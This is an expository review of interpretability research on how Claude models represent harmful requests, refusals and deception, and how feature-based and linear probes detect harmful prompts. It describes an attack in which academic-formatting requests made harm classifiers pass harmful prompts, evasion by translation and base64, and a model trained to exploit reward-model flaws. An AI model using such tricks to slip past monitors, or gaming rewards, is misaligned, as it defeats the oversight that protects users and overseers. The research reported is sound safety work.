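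The 1M dictionary has a single entry for making weapons or drugs, while the 34M dictionary has one for making drugs and others for bombs and weapons. This looks like feature splitting, but confirming it would require comparing the features' directions, which the appendix doesn't give.

Templeton and colleagues report one successful clamping result in this area, for a feature related to "developing methamphetamine". This feature was one of the five features for which their alternative to clamping gave no useful results. They don't give its ID or the text Claude wrote.

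### Attribution and the general harm feature

The researchers found one of the paper's crime features, a general harm feature, by using attribution to explain a refusal. Attribution is a short calculation that compares two possible next words.

The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by $L$, the first token is $e^L$ times as likely as the second. To study a refusal, we can let $L$ be the logit of "cannot" minus the logit of a comparison word (or the average logit of all tokens).

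We then need to know how $L$ depends on the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ at the layer the dictionary covers. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ is a list of numbers, one for each dimension, that gives the change in $L$ per unit of change in that dimension. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, at length 1. The dot product $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}$ is the change in $L$ for each unit of the feature, and multiplying by $a_i$ accounts for how active the feature is. The result estimates how much $L$ would fall if we set the feature to zero, which would move the residual stream from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} - a_i\mathbf{d}_i$.

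Here is an example with invented features in three dimensions. Suppose the gradient is $\mathbf{g} = (1,\ 0.5,\ -0.25)$.

| Invented feature | Activation | Direction | Dot product with $\mathbf{g}$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crime | 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| chemistry | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| schoolwork | 2 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The chemistry feature is the most active but has little effect on the choice of word. Removing the crime feature would lower $L$ by about 3, making "cannot" about 20 times less likely relative to the comparison word. The schoolwork feature has a negative attribution because it pushes the model towards answering.

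Attribution takes little compute because a single backward pass gives the gradient at every token, whereas measuring the true effects requires a separate run for each active feature at each token. But the gradient is only accurate for small changes, and setting a strong feature to zero is a large change.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for instructions on making methamphetamine and started its reply with "I". They ranked the features by their attribution to "cannot" as the next word. The general harm feature ranked highest.

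This is better evidence of a role in refusals than a list of activating contexts, because it concerns the word Claude itself chooses in a realistic conversation. It also suggests that, by the middle of the model, Claude has moved from representing a particular illegal drug to representing something like "harmful", and that the refusal depends on the broader concept.

The evidence is thin, however. The paper doesn't give the size of the attribution, the comparison word or the second-ranked feature, so the top feature could account for most of the refusal or a small part of it. The paper gives only one prompt, about drugs, which are just one of the kinds of harm that activate the feature. To show that the feature's role is general, the researchers would have needed to find it near the top for refusals about stolen cards and racist abuse as well. They could also have set it to zero and checked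 whether Claude still refused. Anthropic later traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku in much more detail.

The paper doesn't give the general harm feature's ID, so matching it to the oddly placed appendix entry 1M/954062 is an inference. Both cover credit card theft, a specific detail that makes this match seem much more likely than another candidate, 34M/6799349, whose label mentions violence, illegality, discrimination and sexual content.

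### Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons prompts

A single feature may be a poor detector of harm, but a classifier can combine thousands of features. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether this helps to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

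The alternative to features is a linear probe, a classifier that works directly on the model's raw activity. A probe doesn't need a dictionary, so features have to beat it to justify the considerable effort of training one. Bricken and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on activity from the middle layer. They penalised the feature classifier in a way that sets most of its weights to zero, which left a list of features short enough for a person to read.

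The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set called "human". They ran the experiment on a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. For Claude, they used a new dictionary of about a million features, so the results don't directly concern 34M/25499719 or the other features on the May list.

A prompt has many tokens, but a classifier needs one number per feature, so the researchers tried using either each feature's activation on the last token or its highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). On Claude, features with max-pooling did best on the synthetic prompts, while raw activity did slightly better on the "human" set. The researchers don't know why the results differed. They suggest that max-pooling may overfit to quirks of the synthetic data because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active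 features per prompt.

Features had no advantage on the "human" set, which matters more for monitoring real users, assuming people wrote it.

The feature classifier did better than the raw one on unfamiliar formats. One test set consisted of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw one 0.90. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. In another example, text-message spelling changed the raw classifier's verdict on a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia, but not the feature classifier's.

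#### The dictionary's training data

The results depended heavily on the text used to train the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues included a large share of synthetic biology text, which made up 90% of the mixture in the translation test. The extra biology text improved the feature classifier on every set except "human".

The conversation format also mattered. If a model has learned from text with "Human:" and "Assistant:" tags, as Claude has, the dictionary and the classifier need to be trained on text with those tags too. The three dictionaries from May 2024 were not. A feature classifier based on them would probably have done worse, and the same limitation applies to using the published crime and weapons features to detect harmful requests.

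The dictionary also leaves out useful information. The researchers trained a classifier on only the error, the part of Claude's activity that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activity. They didn't investigate why, but suggest that shrinkage leaves a trace of every active feature in the error. Where the features had done worse than raw activity, adding the error to them closed the gap.

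#### A feature for academic formatting

The most useful result was finding a misleading feature, which had a large weight towards "harmless" and was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings. Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous, but the classifier had learned to associate it with harmless requests because of a coincidence in its training data. The feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

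The researchers turned this into an attack. They took 300 prompts that both classifiers had correctly rated as harmful and made three versions of each, adding a different request to each version, for things like an abstract or 2,000 words with references. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless. Phrases that the researchers found by examining the raw activity, mostly polite thanks, were far less effective.

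The raw classifier had the same weakness, but nobody could have seen this from its weights. So the dictionary helped reveal what was wrong with the data, even though the feature classifier was no more robust to the attack.

Bricken and colleagues also built decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no questions. The simplest tree was easy to follow and used three features, including one for dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than the linear classifiers. The researchers concluded that raw activity is a strong baseline and may be the better choice when accuracy matters most.

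### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a clearer negative result for features. Using a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse).

The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. To make the task harder, they also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

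The linear probe was almost perfect on these new prompts, and the dictionaries lost information that the probe needed. The researchers had expected features to do best, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concepts that matter, while one that can use any direction in the model's activity might pick up accidental patterns.

| Measure | Training prompts | Similar prompts held back from training | New sources and jailbreaks |
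|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of linear probe on raw activity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe used the original dictionary's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with a dictionary further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The best single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe that combined about 20 features fitted them well, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Further training the dictionaries on the model's own conversations closed only about half the gap. The lack of conversations in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries' training data is therefore probably one of several reasons to doubt them as detectors.

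I suspect single features fail largely because a harmful topic is different from a harmful intention. Someone who asks how many words are in a bomb threat mentions a threat but wants a number. The labels on Anthropic's list mostly describe topics, and a feature for bomb-making could be active on both this question and a harmful request. A probe trained on examples of intent can combine many directions to separate the two.

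Smith and colleagues considered several explanations, including that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary lacks some necessary features, and that the dictionary represents accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They thought a mixture was likely.

They too found features useful for checking data. One of the features that best separated their two original datasets activated on question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. They corrected the data before running the main comparison. This helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same pattern, so the experiment slightly understates the dictionary's contribution.

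Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team shifted away from basic research on sparse autoencoders. It described the autoencoders as a tool worth keeping but unlikely to transform the field.

#### Was this a fair test?

Sam Marks, who had worked on the SHIFT method for removing unwanted features from a classifier, objected to the conclusion. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with every concept present and cleanly separated, might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that we can learn little about dictionaries from the answer. He would rather test cases where a person reads the features and excludes the ones that shouldn't count, as the DeepMind team could have done with the question mark feature.

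One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had also considered failures on other tasks and known defects in the dictionaries. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but he thought such a large gap meant that the features had not captured the right concept, or that there was no such concept to find.

Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model might have its own concept close to harmful intent that doesn't quite match how people label the prompts. A probe trained on those labels would then beat a feature for the model's concept. The commenter suggested predicting something about the model instead, such as whether it will refuse.

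The comparison was fair for the purpose of catching harmful requests, which depends on predicting the labels. These objections have some force if the question is whether dictionaries reveal how a model works internally. The general harm feature, for instance, might predict Claude's refusals better than it predicts which requests are dangerous.

### Features against simple probes since then

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared features with simpler probes in difficult conditions. Features did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also identify misleading patterns in a dataset about as well as features could, which weakens the best argument for features in both Anthropic's and DeepMind's experiments.

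Kantamneni and Engels had been more hopeful in their first report, whose title described feature probes as good for "Absolutely something!". They later added a note that their results had become substantially more negative. The note is also relevant to Anthropic's max-pooling result. Feature probes improved when they could use the whole text, but they lost most of their advantage when the researchers compared them with an attention probe.

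An attention probe learns which tokens to consider. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2026 paper, defines its score as

$$\text{score} = \text{softmax}(A\boldsymbol{\theta}_q)^{\top}A\boldsymbol{\theta}_v$$

where each row of $A$ is the model's activity at one token. The weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}_v$ give every token a harm score, and the weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}_q$ determine how much each token counts towards the total. (Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.) One incriminating phrase in a long prompt can then decide the outcome, which is the main attraction of max-pooling, and the probe doesn't need a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had suggested trying something like this but hadn't tested it.

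Features might still be useful when there are very few examples to learn from, as they were in Templeton and colleagues' comparison, though that comparison tested steering rather than detection. The title of the 2026 paper suggests that a detector may need only a few harmful examples, but the paper compares raw and feature probes, so the title isn't evidence for either kind.

Simple probes have problems too, including false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to models derived from these. The probes kept a similar AUC even where the direction for harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. DeepMind's near-perfect score is therefore not a good reason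 to expect near-perfect monitoring. The training data for DeepMind's linear probe included harmful words in harmless tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good alarm either, because the AUC only measures whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. An alarm also needs a threshold, and the study found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts into separate groups for training, validating and testing a feature probe. It sets the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless prompts in the validation group trigger a false alarm. This is sensible, but the 5% applies to prompts like those in that group. A hospital or a chemistry department would need to measure the false alarm rate again on its own users' questions,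 whichever kind of probe it chose.

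## Harmful-request features and refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature contributed more to one refusal than any other feature did. But Anthropic's dictionary covered only the middle of the model, so the researchers couldn't see which earlier features had activated the harm feature or how it led to the word "cannot".

By March 2025, Anthropic had a method for tracing a refusal through every layer of a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One example in the second paper is the model's refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia.

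### The cross-layer transcoder

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so its features describe what the model represents at one point in the network but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Its features can replace the neurons, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects a later one without interpreting the neurons in between.

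A cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers together. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features at that layer are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell})$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ contains the encoder weights. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The predicted output of the neurons at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

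$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to\ell}\mathbf{a}^{1} + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to\ell}\mathbf{a}^{2} + \dots + W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell}\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ contains the weights from the features at layer $k$ to the output at layer $\ell$. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against a penalty on active features, but here accuracy is summed over all layers.

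Letting features act across layers makes the results much easier to read. On a prompt that matched capitals with countries, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. But if the model really does build up the concept over several layers, the shorter path misdescribes how it works.

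Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all of the model's layers. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 34 million for a single layer, so the Haiku dictionary has far fewer features per layer. On average, 235 of the Haiku features are active on each token.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one token of output on one prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features. The features don't reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so they add the difference back at each layer and token. Each difference becomes an error node, which can influence features but has no inputs and no known meaning.

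The graph also holds the attention patterns fixed at what the model computed on that prompt. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, and the pattern determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. The graph can therefore show what information moved from "ammonia" to a later token, but not why the model moved it.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

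$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to the number that goes into its JumpReLU. Here is an example with invented numbers for a harmful-request feature with a threshold of 1.

| Invented source | Activation | Connection | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger of mixing chemicals | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
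| request from a user | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| cleaning | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| error node | | | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 2.8, which is above the threshold, so the harmful-request feature has an activation of 2.8. Without the danger feature, the total would be 0.8 and the harmful-request feature would be off. The error node contributes 0.5, and what it represents is unknown.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and convert the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1. In the example, the danger feature has a share of 2.0 out of 3.4, or 59%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the harmful-request feature provided half the input to a refusal feature, and the refusal feature provided 80% of the input to the word "I", the path from danger to "I" would have a strength of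 0.59 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.24. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

Here $A$ is the table of shares, and its powers cover paths of one step, two steps and so on. Removing nodes and edges with little influence typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, while the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%.

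The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so a researcher sorts them into groups by hand. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts might form one group because they play the same role in this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. The paper tests this on questions about US state capitals, whose circuit researchers had already worked out by hand, so it is hard to know how well it would handle something as vague as harm.

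Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing groups of features in the real model and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. They need this test because the graph describes a substitute model built from features, which may reach the same answer as Claude in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust either to fit them.

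### Bleach, ammonia and a refusal

Mixing bleach and ammonia produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with both, but will write one for either alone. The request is a good test because no single word in it is a reason to refuse, so Claude has to use the knowledge that the two substances are dangerous together.

Anthropic trained Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues built the graph for the word "I". That word is only a proxy for the decision to refuse, and it would be a poor one for a request whose helpful answer might also start with "I". It works well for this request because few advertisements for cleaning products start with "I".

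The main path through the graph has five stages:

1. Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia are active on those words. Others represent the format of the conversation, with a human making a request and an assistant about to reply.
2. The features for the substances activate features for the dangers of mixing bleach, ammonia and related household products such as vinegar.
3. These activate a group of harmful-request features, which are active when a user asks the assistant for something harmful.
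4. The harmful-request features activate features for an assistant refusing.
5. The refusal features activate features for saying "I" at the start of a refusal, which make "I" the most likely next word.

The researchers note that the last three groups are hard to separate in practice. A feature that is active on harmful requests is usually also active on text just before a refusal, so examples of its activity often can't show which group it belongs in.

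When the researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude itself, the later groups and the reply changed broadly as the graph predicted.

The graph also includes features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features suppress. Lindsey and colleagues suspect this happens because Claude was trained so strongly to apologise and decline. If they are right, that training suppressed an explicit warning, which would probably have been more useful than a standard refusal to someone who didn't know the mixture was dangerous.

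Unlike the methamphetamine refusal in Claude 3 Sonnet, this refusal can be traced from the names of two ordinary products to a fact about chemistry, and from that fact to a judgement about the request. The chemistry distinguishes this request from one for a harmless advertisement, which would have the same conversation format and also include the word "cleaning".

### Other harms and other refusals

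One graph can't show whether Claude refuses other requests in the same way, so Lindsey and colleagues also looked at feature connections that don't depend on a particular prompt, which they call global weights.

The simplest global weight between two features measures how well the output of the earlier one matches what the later one reads. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so a feature for cookery might have a large virtual weight to a harmful-request feature by accident, even if the two were never active together. To remove such accidents, the researchers adjust the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$:

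$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of feature $i$, weighting each token by feature $j$'s activation there. Suppose the virtual weight is 0.9 for the cookery feature and 0.2 for an assassination feature. If the fraction is 0 for cookery and 1.5 for assassination, the adjusted weights are 0 and 0.3, so the assassination feature now ranks higher.

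The researchers started from a general harmful-request feature and followed these weights back to earlier features. Many of these earlier features represented specific harms and were also active outside conversations. The three published examples are features for assassination, criminals and blackmail.

The adjustment can overstate how strongly one feature influences another. Ameisen and colleagues found that some connections with tiny virtual weights had large adjusted weights because the two features were so often active together. An assassination feature could therefore rank highly mainly because requests about assassination are usually harmful, even if it did little to activate the harmful-request feature.

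The global weights also leave out influence between tokens through attention. Harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the reply, while a feature for a particular harm may be active only on the words that name it, so any influence between them would have to pass through attention. The published features are a reasonable sample of what feeds into the harmful-request features, but the full set could be quite different.

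The researchers also followed the weights forward and found refusal features deeper in the model. To check these against real refusals, they made attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should generally refuse. They then ranked features by their average influence across the graphs.

Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and they were strongly connected to one another in the global weights. Their output directions formed loose clusters with different meanings. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. They compare this with research that describes refusal directions as a cone, meaning that many positive mixtures of a few directions can produce a refusal.

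This evidence is much broader than the bleach and ammonia graph, but less detailed. Reading one graph can take a researcher more than an hour, so reading 200 would take at least five weeks of full-time work. An average influence score can be calculated without reading the graphs, but it doesn't show whether a feature played the same part in each request. Lindsey and colleagues don't give the exact number of features, the size of the clusters or how many of the 200 requests Claude refused.

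### Is refusal more than one direction?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in a wide range of openly available models. That seems hard to reconcile with several dozen features in loose clusters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) suggests how both findings could be right.

The researchers collected 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions, requests for things a chatbot can't do, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on the set. In Gemma 2, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The table gives some exact values from the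 first version of the paper.

| Two kinds of refusal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.917 |
| Hate speech and unqualified professional advice | 0.746 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.415 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.127 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous and incomplete requests | −0.062 |

The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly the same. The large differences are between refusing harmful requests and declining for other reasons, such as missing information. For harmful requests alone, a single direction is a much better approximation than a reader would expect from the paper's title.

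The researchers then pushed Gemma along each direction while it answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful. The choice of direction made little difference to how often it refused. At a high strength, the hate speech direction made it refuse every prompt. The direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction did change the style of the refusals. Some directions produced moral judgements, and others produced short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

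Many sparse autoencoder features were active across several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or style. Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions apparently amplifies the shared features enough to cause a refusal, and the remaining features shape the wording.

Claude's features could work similarly, with different harms leading to a common set of refusal features. But Joad and colleagues took their autoencoder readings from a single token just before the reply, when the model had already processed the request. Their shared features therefore resemble the later stages of the bleach and ammonia graph. The study provides little evidence about how a particular danger leads a model to refuse.

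The method could also exaggerate the differences between directions. An average over prompts about hate speech reflects the topic as well as the refusal, so two directions could differ because of their topics even if the refusal part were identical. An identical refusal part would also explain why the directions had such similar effects.

### The two-level account

Lindsey and colleagues propose that two groups of features contribute to Claude's refusals. Features for particular harms, such as one for backdoors in the context of hacking, are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. Harmful-request features are active on many kinds of harm, mostly in conversations where the user has asked for something harmful or inappropriate. The features for particular harms help activate the harmful-request features.

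During pretraining, Claude learned to represent backdoors, blackmail and assassination from news reports, novels and forums. Anthropic then trained it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers hypothesize that this later training connected the existing features to more general harmful-request features, which lead to a refusal. Claude would not have needed to relearn what blackmail is, only to learn to refuse requests for help with it.

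The connections in the finished model support the claim that there are two groups, though the weaknesses of the global weights limit this evidence. The evidence about training is more indirect. Anthropic also trained some dictionaries only on pretraining data, and these had very few refusal features, as we would expect if refusal features came from later training.

But we would expect the same result even if the hypothesis were false. An assistant rarely refuses anything in ordinary web pages, so a dictionary trained on them is unlikely to learn refusal features, whatever the model can represent. A better test would use the same conversations to compare Claude before and after its refusal training. If the earlier version had features for particular harms but no harmful-request features, that would support the hypothesis much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues describe their evidence only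 as suggestive.

Another experiment in the same paper makes the hypothesis more plausible. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional study, and Anthropic then trained it to act on them.

Lindsey and colleagues then trained a dictionary on the model using only pretraining-style text, including the fictional documents. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about the study or the flaws. But it was also active on all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and on only one of them without that format. The later training had apparently tied a concept from documents to the role of the assistant. Refusal training could have done the same for concepts such as blackmail,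 although Anthropic deliberately created an unusual model for this experiment.

#### Evidence from other models

Research also suggests that open models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that a model's activity at the end of the user's instruction depends mainly on whether the instruction is harmful, while its activity at the tokens that follow depends on whether the model will refuse.

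*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar order across the layers of a multilingual model. The harm direction appeared in the middle layers and was almost the same in English and several Indian languages. The change that accompanied refusal came mostly in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (cosine similarity of at most 0.10).

However, models seem to differ in what makes them refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two of them, though the evidence was causal for only one of those two. In a third, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. These results don't show which pattern Claude follows.

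These studies mostly support the distinction between harmful requests and refusals. A direction that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones is much more like Claude's harmful-request features than like a feature for blackmail. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* is more relevant to the link from particular topics to refusal. It traced a refusal direction back to earlier features and found that a feature for sexual content was the most influential for a prompt about hugging.

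The two-level account would also help explain why features for harmful topics are poor detectors of harmful intent, since only a request should activate harmful-request features. These features aren't fully reliable either, because Claude can recognise a harmful topic without them activating.

### Comparing the Sonnet and Haiku dictionaries

Most of the harm features Anthropic listed for Claude 3 Sonnet resemble Haiku's features for particular harms. These Sonnet features are labeled by subject, such as smallpox, phishing or people planning terrorist attacks, and their published examples come from web pages and similar text. Few of the labels refer to a user asking an assistant for something.

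The dictionaries differ in ways that could produce this pattern even if the two models were alike.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| What the features rebuild | Residual stream at one middle layer | Output of the neurons at every layer |
| Features in the largest dictionary | 34 million, of which about 12 million are live | 30 million across all layers |
| Active features per token | Fewer than 300 | 235 on average |
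| Missing from the reconstruction | Up to 35% of the variance | Normalised error of 21.7% |
| Conversations in the dictionary's training text | No | Apparently yes |
| Conversations in the published examples | No | Yes, from two public collections |

The errors in the fourth row measure different things, so they don't show which dictionary is more complete. The fifth row is an inference from Lindsey and colleagues' statement that the dictionary for the model with the hidden goal followed their usual method, except that it was trained only on pretraining data.

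The layer matters as well as the lack of conversations. In Haiku, refusal features lie in later layers than the harmful-request features that activate them. A dictionary for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore miss most of that model's refusal features. It didn't miss all of them, since Anthropic's October 2024 steering experiments included a refusal feature from the 34M dictionary.

Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature doesn't fit clearly into either group. Like a harmful-request feature, it covers many kinds of harm and contributed to a refusal. But its examples came from data without conversations, whereas Haiku's harmful-request features are active mostly in conversations. It may represent harm in general, whether or not anyone asks for help with it.

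For now, we can match features in Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku only by their labels, which isn't enough to call them the same. The two models don't share a set of coordinates, so we can't compare their features' directions by measuring the angle between them. Both models have a feature for backdoors in software, for example. The one in Sonnet is also active on pictures of hidden cameras, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report whether the one in Haiku is active on anything similar.

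Comparing labels could also make the two models seem more different than they are. Haiku has a feature for blackmail and the list of Claude 3 Sonnet features doesn't include one, but that list is far from complete.

A fairer comparison would run the same texts through both models and check which features activate on the same passages. The texts would need to include stories about blackmail, requests for help committing it and victims' requests for advice. Two features that responded similarly to all three kinds of text would be a much better match than two with similar labels.

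### Limits of the Haiku evidence

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even there they believe they have found only a small part of what Claude does. The bleach and ammonia graph shows that this kind of path exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how many refusals follow such a path. We also don't know whether the success rate for refusals is above or below a quarter.

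The graphs are worst at explaining why something didn't happen, such as why Claude didn't refuse a harmful request, and these cases matter most for safety. The graphs display only active features, so they can't show why the refusal features were off. Researchers can compare the prompt with a similar one that Claude refuses, but they need a suitable pair and some idea of what to look for.

Error nodes can also hide the cause of a refusal. Claude refused a request for malicious software in which some words were badly garbled, and nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes. The refusal features were active, so the researchers could see the refusal but couldn't trace what had activated those features.

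Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain how information about bleach and ammonia reached the token where Claude began its reply. Later work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread begins to explain how refusal and attention affect each other. It describes a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when a model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When a multiple-choice question followed a harmful statement, this feature interfered with the parts of attention that normally pick out the correct answer, and the model withheld that answer.

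The tests on Claude itself are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers, and used the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group matters, but they probably overstate its importance. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after a small change, the substitute model built from features responded much like the real model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over more layers, which is a problem for tracing a refusal path that runs from the first words of a prompt to the model's last layers.

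Feature labels are also unreliable. In a study of addition, the researchers could test each feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had mislabelled several features when relying on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be much worse for the many similar refusal features, which have no complete set of test cases.

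The method also needs short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues had not used it on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding even a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours. Many real requests are far longer, and whether they are harmful may depend on something the user said much earlier.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tries to get around this by building graphs from whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In one test, the researchers gave a model 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to a different paragraph. For every question, the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than it was for a neutral question. A similar graph might show which part of a long conversation led to a refusal,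 but it would lose the word-by-word detail that made the bleach and ammonia case clear.

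## Manipulation and deception features, from Claude 3 Sonnet to the model reports of 2026

Requests about scams, drugs and weapons are dangerous because of what a user might do with Claude's help, whereas with deception the danger may come from Claude itself. Templeton and colleagues hope that features will eventually let people reliably tell whether a model is lying to them. But their dictionaries learned from human-written text, and the published examples are mostly dialogue and forum posts about people who scheme, wait or keep quiet.

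### Four features and their contexts

The paper's section on deception and power-seeking lists five features. One activates on discussion of self-improving AI systems. The table compares the names of the other four with their appendix labels and published excerpts.

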